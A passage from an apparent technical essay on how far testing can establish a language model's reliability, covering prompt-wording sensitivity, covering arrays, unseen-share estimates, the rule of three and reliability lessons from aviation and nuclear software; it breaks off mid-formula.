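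Another approach is to train the model with a guaranteed limit, L, on its rate of change. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports doing this with a small language model of 145 million parameters. With L below 10, the model reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text, against 39.4 percent for an ordinary baseline model. Matching the baseline required raising L to 10²⁶⁴. The model's real rate of change is probably far lower, because such guarantees combine the worst case of every layer, but a limit of 10²⁶⁴ would not rule out any change in behaviour that a tester could care about.

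### How much wording changes the result

Without a guaranteed limit, testers can still measure how often harmless changes to a prompt change the output. A small model's answers can vary widely with wording. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes five wordings of one counting task given to Llama 3.2 3B. The correct answer was 10. Two wordings produced it, two produced 8 and one produced 14.

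Formatting can matter as much as wording. Many benchmark prompts include a few worked examples before the real question. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating these examples, and tried 30 options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, GPT-4o scored 79 percent with "@" and 33 percent with "?". Its average over all 30 was 69 percent, so most separators lowered the score far less than "?" did.

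Some of these swings may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, noted that automatic scoring often looks for an answer in a rigid format, or compares the probabilities the model gives the listed options, and so can mark a correct answer wrong. They put questions from six benchmarks into 12 templates and gave them to seven models. Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates. When another language model compared each response with the correct answer, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

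That is good evidence that average accuracy can be stable, but weaker evidence about individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers, and only 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. They considered this agreement high, and for comparing models it may be. But a tester who assumes that a model that passes one prompt will also pass its rewordings would find exceptions for about a quarter of these questions.

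An average can stay the same while individual results change, because gains and losses cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this with 13 models, using settings that removed random variation from the answers. They compared the verdict on each original question (correct, incorrect or not attempted) with the most common verdict across its rewordings. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. For the small model Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 16.9 percent either way, but the verdict differed for 23 percent of the questions.

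Larger models were more consistent. On school maths problems, GPT-4.1's result varied with the wording for 15 percent of problems, but its usual result differed from its result on the original wording for only 3 percent. Some of that 15 percent may be due to rewordings that changed the question. Human checkers agreed that a reworded question asked the same thing in 92 to 98 percent of cases, and since each problem had several rewordings, a small share of bad ones could affect a larger share of problems.

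Wording still affects models newer than GPT-4.1. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores the creature's structural novelty. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 with the original prompt and between 2.13 and 5.07 with five rewordings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original and 6.57 with a version that used "picture", "organism" and "a planet other than Earth". Each rewording had only ten answers, and one added that the creature had "evolved", so chance and small changes of meaning probably explain part of the spread. Still, all four models tested scored higher with the "organism" version than with the original.

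Other recent tests found much less sensitivity. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models attend first to a living being or to an object when both need help. Rewriting 262 of its questions produced no statistically reliable shift in the overall behaviour of four models, though changes on individual questions could have cancelled out. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of its instructions left 84 to 89 percent of the labels unchanged.

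A model's behaviour is therefore partly regular. A passed test is evidence about other wordings of the same request, and a tester can measure the strength of that evidence by trying some of them. The result is a frequency, such as 87 percent agreement, that applies to the kind of rewording tested. Unlike a Lipschitz limit, it doesn't rule out failure on a particular wording.

Testers also cannot check wordings and questions separately. Sadrieh (2026) examined four models in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* and found that a wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54 percent of the variability in results on individual examples. A wording that works well on one set of questions can therefore fail on another, even if the model handles the second set well with a different wording.

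A grader that is itself a language model can add to the problem, because its instructions are also a prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses under 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, while the share for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points. By subject, verdicts varied by up to 39.6 points on copyright requests and not at all on harassment requests. The grader that Hua and colleagues used had an easier task, since it could compare each response with a known correct answer.

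### Sorting prompts into classes

If testers can't interpolate between prompts, they can try sorting prompts into classes and testing each class. For a thermostat, "colder than the setting by more than half a degree" could be one class. A single test covers a class if the product treats every member alike. The 25.5 °C fault breaks this condition, but programmers who can inspect the code can find such special cases and give them their own classes.

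Combinatorial testing extends this idea to inputs with several attributes. Suppose a tester describes prompts by ten attributes, such as language, length, tone, subject and the user's stated profession, and allows four values for each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The tester can instead choose a smaller set of prompts in which every pair of values from different attributes appears together at least once.

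A smaller case shows how this saves tests. Take three attributes with two values each: polite or rude, short or long, English or French. There are eight combinations, but these four prompts include every pair:

| Tone | Length | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | Short | English |
| Polite | Long | French |
| Rude | Short | French |
| Rude | Long | English |

The tests will reveal any failure that always occurs when a prompt is both rude and short, or both long and French, but not a failure that occurs only when a prompt is rude, short and English.

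Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 value pairs to include. Each prompt includes 45 of them. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists an array of 24 tests that covers every pair for 12 four-valued attributes. Deleting two of its columns leaves an array for ten attributes, so 24 prompts are enough. NIST notes that the smallest possible size of a covering array is generally unknown, but here it can't be much below 24. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the minimum for seven four-valued attributes, and ten attributes need at least as many tests as seven.

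Covering larger combinations takes more tests. With only six attributes of four values each, there are 4,096 possible tests. The smallest array that Colbourn and colleagues found to cover every combination of values for any four of those attributes has 340 tests.

The method assumes that no failure involves more than a certain number of attributes. If that holds, covering all combinations of that many attributes is effectively equivalent to testing everything, according to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019). Evidence from ordinary software suggests that the number is often small. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies of real programs in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90 percent of failures. This makes sense for code that people write. NIST (2016)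 explained in a talk that interactions between inputs affect the path through a program. A programmer might write a rule for customers who are under 18 and paying by card, but will seldom write one that depends on seven conditions at once.

Language models contain no such written rules. Any token in the prompt can influence the output through the weights, so there is no similar reason to expect failures to depend on only two or three attributes, though they might. *TestifAI* (2026) describes combinatorial testing as already in use for deep learning, on the same assumption that failures depend on only a few attributes. Testers can check this assumption on a small scale by running every combination of a few attributes and seeing which failures a reduced set of tests would have missed. *M³-Test* (2026) does this with a complete library of tests for models that answer questions about images.

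The harder problem is that free text has no predefined list of attributes. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first reduce continuous quantities to a finite set of values. With text, they must also decide which features to count, and that choice determines what the tests guarantee. *M³-Test* gives an example. If testers treat the image version and the text version as two attributes, covering every pair means running every image version with every text version. If they instead describe each version by the type and strength of its change, they have four attributes and can cover every pair with fewer tests. Both sets of tests achieve complete pair coverage, but the smaller one omits many combinations of image and text versions.

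Each of the 24 prompts is also only one of countless texts that fit the same description. A short, rude request in French about tax law can be written in many ways, and the rewording experiments show that the model may succeed with one and fail with another. The average value pair appears in only one and a half of the 24 prompts, so if a pair causes trouble in one wording out of 100, the tests will almost certainly miss it. Writing 300 different texts for each of the 24 rows would help, but the result would then also depend on how those texts were sampled, not just on the covering array.

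### Measuring coverage inside the network

Testers of ordinary software often measure what share of the code their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same code and only the numbers differ. In 2017, DeepXplore therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. It generated new inputs meant to activate more neurons and make similar networks disagree.

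Activating a neuron once shows little about how it will behave in other combinations. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that trying to increase neuron coverage could produce tests that exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured a narrower range of outputs. *M³-Test* cites this gap between neuron coverage and finding defects as a reason to judge a set of tests by the failures it exposes, instead of by input coverage alone.

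*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) proposes a newer measure for testing programs that a language model writes from a description in a prompt. It measures how much of the description the tests cover, instead of how much of the resulting code. Using this measure to guide the tests uncovered over 30 percent more faults than using code coverage. However, the description is one known text of limited length. The measure helps developers test the program generated from that text, but it does not measure how the model would respond to other descriptions.

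### Estimating what the sample has not shown

A tester can estimate how much of real use falls outside the kinds of situation seen so far, without assuming that similar prompts get similar responses. Suppose a company draws 10,000 conversations at random from real use and sorts each into one kind, such as disputing a bill or asking for a recipe. Fifty kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is that 50/10,000, or 0.5 percent, of use falls in kinds that haven't appeared yet.

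When one conversation is removed from the sample, its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind appeared exactly once in the full sample. Repeating this for every conversation finds 50 whose kind is missing from the rest, which suggests that the next conversation has about a 50 in 10,000 chance of being a new kind.

The algebra gives the same result. If kind j makes up a share pⱼ of use, the probability that it appears exactly once in n conversations is n × pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that appear once. Dividing that number by n gives the sum of pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected share of use in kinds still unseen after n − 1 conversations.

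The figure of 0.5 percent is an estimate, not an upper confidence bound. Another random sample of the same size could easily contain 43 or 57 kinds that appear only once, instead of 50. The estimate also depends heavily on how the company sorts the conversations. Sorting them very finely or very coarsely would give a correct estimate of little use. If every distinct text counted as its own kind, nearly all kinds would appear once and the estimate would be close to 100 percent. If the only kinds were "question" and "other", it would be zero.

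How the company samples conversations matters just as much. If it instead collects all the conversations of a few hundred customers, a rare kind may appear ten times because one customer keeps returning to it. It then doesn't count among the kinds seen once, so the estimate is too low for customers in general.

An unseen share of 0.5 percent could be thousands of very rare kinds or one fairly common kind, and a developer would worry more about the common one. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on the probability of the most common unseen kind. For a sample of 10,000 conversations, each belonging to one kind, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

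The 0.1 percent ceiling comes from a short calculation. A kind that makes up 0.1 percent of use has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045, of never appearing in the sample. At most 1,000 kinds can be that common, since their shares can't add up to more than 100 percent. The probability of missing at least one of them is therefore no more than 1,000 × 0.000045, or 4.5 percent. More common kinds are even less likely to be missing, and there can be fewer of them. If the company had named one kind in advance, the ceiling on its share would be only 0.03 percent. The 0.1 percent ceiling is higher because it applies to every unseen kind at once.

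If the Good–Turing estimate is also about right, the unseen 0.5 percent must contain at least five kinds. One of them could still occur up to 1,000 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

Colombi and colleagues designed their bounds for samples in which one item can belong to several kinds, as a patient's tumour can have several mutations. If a conversation can also belong to several kinds, the company can't calculate a valid ceiling from the sample size alone. It also needs the average number of kinds per conversation, which it can estimate from the same sample. With an average of three, the ceiling rises only slightly, to about 0.11 percent.

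In all of these calculations, a kind of conversation counts as seen after it has appeared once. If the company has had only one billing dispute and it went well, billing disputes count as seen, even if the model would mishandle the next nine.

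## What a random sample can prove about an unbounded input space

A random sample of real use can also put an upper limit on how often a model fails. Testers only have to count the failures, without sorting the conversations into kinds.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on a use drawn at random from the deployment distribution. It passes n independent tests drawn the same way with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1 percent of uses would pass 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A model that fails more often would be even less likely to pass them all.

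The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

| Clean tests | 95% ceiling | 99% ceiling | Failures per billion uses at the 95% ceiling |
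|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 66 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 650,000 | 1,000 |

The 95 percent describes the method, which will set the ceiling below the true failure rate at most 5 percent of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the ceiling, which would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Testers can still calculate a ceiling if a test fails. With one failure in n tests, the ceiling is about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630 for 3,000 tests.

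This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has almost the same margin of error in a country of 5 million people as in one of 500 million. So 3,000 clean tests support the same ceiling for a thermostat with 30,702 combinations of inputs as for a language model with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. The ceiling holds even though the model may answer the same prompt differently next time, because p already averages over both the choice of prompt and the randomness of the answer.

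But the ceiling applies only to the average failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses might fail every time for a group that accounts for 0.1 percent of use, such as the speakers of one language. To put a ceiling on that group's failure rate, testers need a separate random sample of its conversations.

### What the bound takes for granted

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing. This supports 99 percent confidence that the system's chance of failing on a demand is at most 1 in 1,000, provided that every result is graded correctly, the tests are independent, each demand is as likely to come up in testing as in real operation, and the system stays the same.

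If the tests come from a different distribution than real use, the upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the test distribution. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model fails only on prompts that are almost absent from the tests but make up almost all of real use. Passing every test would then place no limit on the model's failure rate in deployment.

Developers can also spoil a random sample by using it to choose the model. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests. If a developer trains 20 such models and gives each its own 3,000 tests, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass, and the developer may then release that one as proven. This mistake is easy to make with automated search, because the search works by keeping whatever scores well. To avoid it, the developer has to draw fresh tests after choosing the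 model.

The tested system also needs the same settings as the released one. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models about 90 safety prompts repeatedly at different temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token). Models with similar scores after a few answers per prompt at temperature zero could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling.

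If the grader catches only a share s of failures, a test reveals a failure with probability s × p, where p is the true failure rate. The ceiling on p after n clean tests then rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the ceiling, so 3,000 clean tests support a ceiling of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. False alarms don't raise the ceiling, but someone has to check them.

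Testers can estimate s by giving the grader known failures. If it catches 50 out of 100, they can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 41 percent of failures like those. The model's real failures may be harder to spot. If the grader always misses one kind, such as a confident and well-written error about drug doses, no number of clean tests can put an upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

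**Near-duplicate prompts.** Many test sets contain groups of prompts written from the same template. If one prompt in a group causes a failure, the others are more likely to as well, so each adds less information than a fresh prompt would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. A set of 3,000 such prompts is then worth about 880 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290. If every prompt in a group always gave the same result, there would really be only 120 tests, with a ceiling of 1 in 40. The correction is an approximation, and Kaur recommends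 modelling the groups directly when the clustering is substantial.

Repetition in real use does not cause this problem. If half of all users ask about the weather, about half of a random sample should be about the weather.

Repeating one prompt many times creates a similar problem, because you learn little about other prompts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

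**Results that stick together.** The worst kind of dependence would make testing useless at any length. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: the failure rate x, and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n clean tests is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

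If λ = x, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, every test repeats the first result, and the probability of a clean run is 1 − x for every n. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing a run of any length. Something like this could happen if the grading program crashed and recorded every test as a pass.

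Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could reasonably have that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 demands, given a 5 percent suspicion that test results are correlated. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands has practically no chance of passing ten million independent tests, so such a record starts to suggest a fault in the testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise reports that a clean record can give less confidence in a failure-rate limit than a record with some failures.

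According to Salako and Zhao, preliminary results suggest that this effect is much weaker if the assessor thinks the system might have no faults. Testers can also reduce the suspicion that the grader misses failures by mixing known failures into the run and checking that the grader flags them.

### How far a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur approaches the same arithmetic by asking how well a clean result distinguishes between two particular failure rates, an elevated rate u and an acceptable rate a. The measure is the likelihood ratio,

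((1 − u)/(1 − a))ⁿ,

which is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one. Multiplying the odds that the model has the elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way.

Two widely used sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and AdvBench, contain 313 and 520 prompts. Kaur's formulas give these values for a clean result on each, treating the prompts as independent:

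| | 313 prompts | 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% ceiling on the failure rate | 0.95% | 0.57% |
| Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 passes every test | 73.1% | 59.4% |
| Likelihood ratio, 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Likelihood ratio, 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Suppose a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After 520 random tests with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers that probability only to 44 percent. So a sample large enough to provide strong evidence about common failures can provide almost none about rare ones.

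Kaur finds that, with 520 tests, one failure outweighs the passes only if the elevated rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000, contrary to the usual intuition that one failure outweighs any number of passes. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure would. A single failure in 520 tests would then count in the model's favour, since a model with the elevated rate should have failed about five times.

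Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With at most 100,000 tests, and an acceptable rate that is half the elevated one, a clean result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above

ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000.

Below that boundary, even the entire budget can't produce this modest shift. Relabelling or combining the results afterwards doesn't help, although a grader that counts more outputs as failures can raise the measured failure rate.

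The boundary is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so ten million tests would lower it to 1.4 in 10 million. It also depends on how much evidence a decision requires. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as costly as needlessly delaying a safe one. This regulator needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean tests for an elevated rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

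### When one in a million is too often

A language model that passes three million random tests could still fail once in a million uses. At a billion uses a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. This may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy translations, but not if they are instructions that help someone build a weapon.

Aviation engineers have faced this problem for decades. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that makes this requirement seem less extreme. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. This implies that each aircraft flies roughly 3,300 hours a year, so the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total and the expected number of failures is 0.1. An aircraft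 also has many critical systems, so the risk from each must be small.

Proving such a rate by testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. The first failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to appear with one copy on test, 11,415 years with 100 copies and 114 years with 10,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that would take about three times as much testing, with no failures. Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies to be tested.

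### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long failure-free record implies about a system's future if nothing else is known about it. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate r per hour, so the probability of surviving t hours is e⁻ʳᵗ. A uniform prior gives every value of r the same weight before testing. After t hours without failure, the weight on each rate is proportional to e⁻ʳᵗ, so high rates lose most of their weight.

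The probability of surviving a further s hours is the total weight after t + s hours divided by the total weight after t hours. Adding up e⁻ʳᵗ over all rates from zero upwards gives 1/t, so the probability is

(1/(t + s))/(1/t) = t/(t + s).

When s = t, this probability is exactly one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failing, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing.

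If we count tests instead of hours and assume a uniform prior on p between 0 and 1, the probability that n tests without a failure will be followed by m uses without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3 million tests without a failure, a model that is used a billion times a day has a 50 percent chance of completing its next 3 million uses without one. Those uses take a little over four minutes. Its chance of completing a full day without a failure is 0.3 percent.

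This prior is too pessimistic for most real systems. It gives as much weight to rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as to rates between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was unrealistic, so they also tried priors that represent real confidence in a system. They found that a short test still adds very little to a strong claim. An observer who sees only 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they believed almost exactly that before the test. For one such prior, the initial probability was already 46 percent.

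### Running more tests

Butler and Finelli's figures depend on how often the system receives an input. A flight controller may process ten a second, so a ten-hour flight involves 360,000 chances to fail, and each must be extremely safe. A slower system has fewer chances, and testers can supply its inputs much faster than they would arrive in reality. For the same one-in-a-billion requirement, and tests that take a tenth of a second each, Butler and Finelli calculated these average times to the first failure:

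| Inputs in real operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They thought the lower rows were optimistic because slow systems usually need more computation for each input. They also warned that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

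A language model fits this table in two ways. For someone who sends it 20 prompts a day, it is a slow system, and a failure rate of one in a million means one failure in about 137 years. For the company, a billion uses a day is more than 11,000 a second. The first view may be right for a failure that harms only the person who asked. If a single failure could harm thousands of strangers, the total number of failures matters, however rarely any one user sees one.

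Running many copies at once is also far easier with a language model than with an aircraft. The computers that answer a billion prompts a day could run 3 billion tests in three days, enough to support a failure-rate ceiling of one in a billion. This would be expensive, but it is a good answer to the objection that testing would take a million years, at least for short exchanges.

The responses must still be graded. If a person needs one minute to judge each response, 3 million responses take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Three billion would take nearly 30,000 years. A program therefore has to do most of the grading, and the claim then depends on how many failures the program misses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same observation about ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. They wrote that faster computers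 had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader had become more important than the number of tests. They also said they had never set a numerical limit on what testing could establish, since the limit differs from system to system.

### Needing fewer tests

Many kinds of failure are acceptable at rates far above one in a billion. If a company can accept one unhelpful answer in 100, 300 tests with no unhelpful answers are enough. The company can set a different target rate for each bad outcome from the same model and reserve the largest tests for the worst outcomes.

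Engineers can also lower the target by adding a second safeguard. Bishop and colleagues describe how this happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software that shuts down the reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler backup system without software could support a stronger reliability claim. After regulators had licensed the reactor, statistically representative testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

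The equivalent for a language model might be a filter that checks its outputs. If the model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 uses and the filter misses one harmful output in 1,000, multiplying the two rates to get one in a million is valid only if the filter's miss rate applies to the harmful outputs this model produces. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone.

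Testers could measure the filter on the model's own failures, but they would need about 3,000 failures to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If the model fails once in 1,000 uses, collecting 3,000 failures takes about 3 million tests, as many as testing the model and filter together.

A more cautious option is to release the system gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose this for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, using safe operation so far to justify each increase in scale. Under the uniform prior, a system with a clean record has only an even chance of running as long again without failure, but about a 91 percent chance of running another tenth as long. Small steps reduce the risk taken at each stage but can't eliminate it, because the tests are now real uses and a failure may hurt someone.

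### Adding evidence from before the tests

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers built it or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Experts find this hard to provide. Conservative Bayesian methods require only one or a few beliefs from the expert, and find the worst conclusion consistent with them.

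In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the system fails exactly once in 2,000 if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495,

or about 1 in 95. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. But a system that always fails can't pass even one test. After 50 clean demands, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 50, and the overall probability drops to 0.000573, or about 1 in 1,750.

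Fifty tests can thus lower the figure a lot for an expert who starts out confident. Further tests bring it closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below, because the expert expressed no belief about lower rates. It can go lower if the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think this can be reasonable for a very simple system with some formal verification of its correctness, a description that is hard to apply to a language model.

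If the prior evidence is weak, cautious assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the number of demands needed to claim a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 without failure. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough, since 4,603/4,649 is about 0.99. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst case within each range. This raised the requirement to between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, roughly ten times as many, depending on where they divided the ranges. For some choices of range, after a single failure no number of later successes could support the claim.

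Salako and Muhammad conclude that claims of extreme reliability still need strong prior beliefs, which must themselves be justified. For a language model, that would take evidence such as the record of earlier versions or a partial explanation of how the model works. A developer's confidence in its own training methods would not be enough unless those methods had a measured record of success.

### What an update does to the evidence

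The upper limit that random tests place on a failure rate applies only to the version tested. When a company retrains a model, or changes its standing instructions or the filter around it, the new version has its own failure rate, and the rule of three cannot bound that rate using the old version's results.

Even a small repair to ordinary software may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse than the original it could be. Programmers can confine many repairs to one part of the code, but retraining a language model to correct one answer adjusts weights that it also uses for unrelated prompts.

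Repeated testing and repair also yields less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

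Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that discarding the old results after a repair and starting again can be too generous. It is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. With one failure on record and a uniform prior, the claim that needed 4,602 failure-free demands then needs 9,229 demands in total. This still assumes that the repair did no harm, which is a bigger assumption for a retrained model.

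The old version's record still counts as evidence if there is good reason to think the new version is at least as reliable. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a conservative Bayesian method for this situation. A simple calculation shows how the evidence weakens with each update. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the old version's failure rate was below some ceiling and 90 percent sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong could be as high as 5 + 10 = 15 percent, so the assessor is guaranteed only 85 percent confidence that the new version's failure rate is below the ceiling. After a second update with the same 90 percent assurance, the guaranteed figure is 75 percent.

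A company might point out that its last ten updates all succeeded. If each update has the same unknown chance of success, and the assessor starts with a uniform prior on that chance, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent, that the next update will succeed. That is too low when a failure could be catastrophic, and the calculation is valid only if the company could tell whether the earlier updates had met the target.

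New tests can rebuild the evidence, and the first few hundred are the most useful because they would expose any large increase in failures. After 300 tests without a failure, the ceiling on the new version's failure rate is 1 in 100, based on those tests alone. Restoring the ceiling to 1 in a million without relying on the old version's results takes 3 million new tests, so a company that updates its model every month would need 36 million tests a year.

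## Whether test prompts represent real use

If users send a different mix of prompts from the one tested, the true failure rate can exceed the upper bound implied by a test with no failures. Two inequalities limit how far it can exceed that bound.

### How far a shift can raise the failure rate

For each prompt x, let T(x) be its share of test prompts, D(x) its share of prompts in deployment, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. The failure rate in testing, r_T, is the sum of T(x) × f(x) over all prompts. The failure rate in deployment, r_D, is the sum of D(x) × f(x) over all prompts.

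The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts. If 3 percent of test prompts but 10 percent of real prompts are in Spanish, the distance is at least 7 percentage points. The deployment rate can exceed the test rate by no more than this distance:

r_D ≤ r_T + TV(T, D).

The inequality holds because the failure rate in real use minus the failure rate in the tests equals the sum of (D(x) − T(x)) × f(x). This sum is largest, and equals the distance, when the model always fails on prompts that are more common in real use than in the tests and never fails on the rest. Tian (2024) derives the inequality for classifiers, with an extra term for cases where the correct answer differs between the two settings.

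The other inequality multiplies instead of adding. If M is the largest value of D(x)/T(x) for any prompt, then

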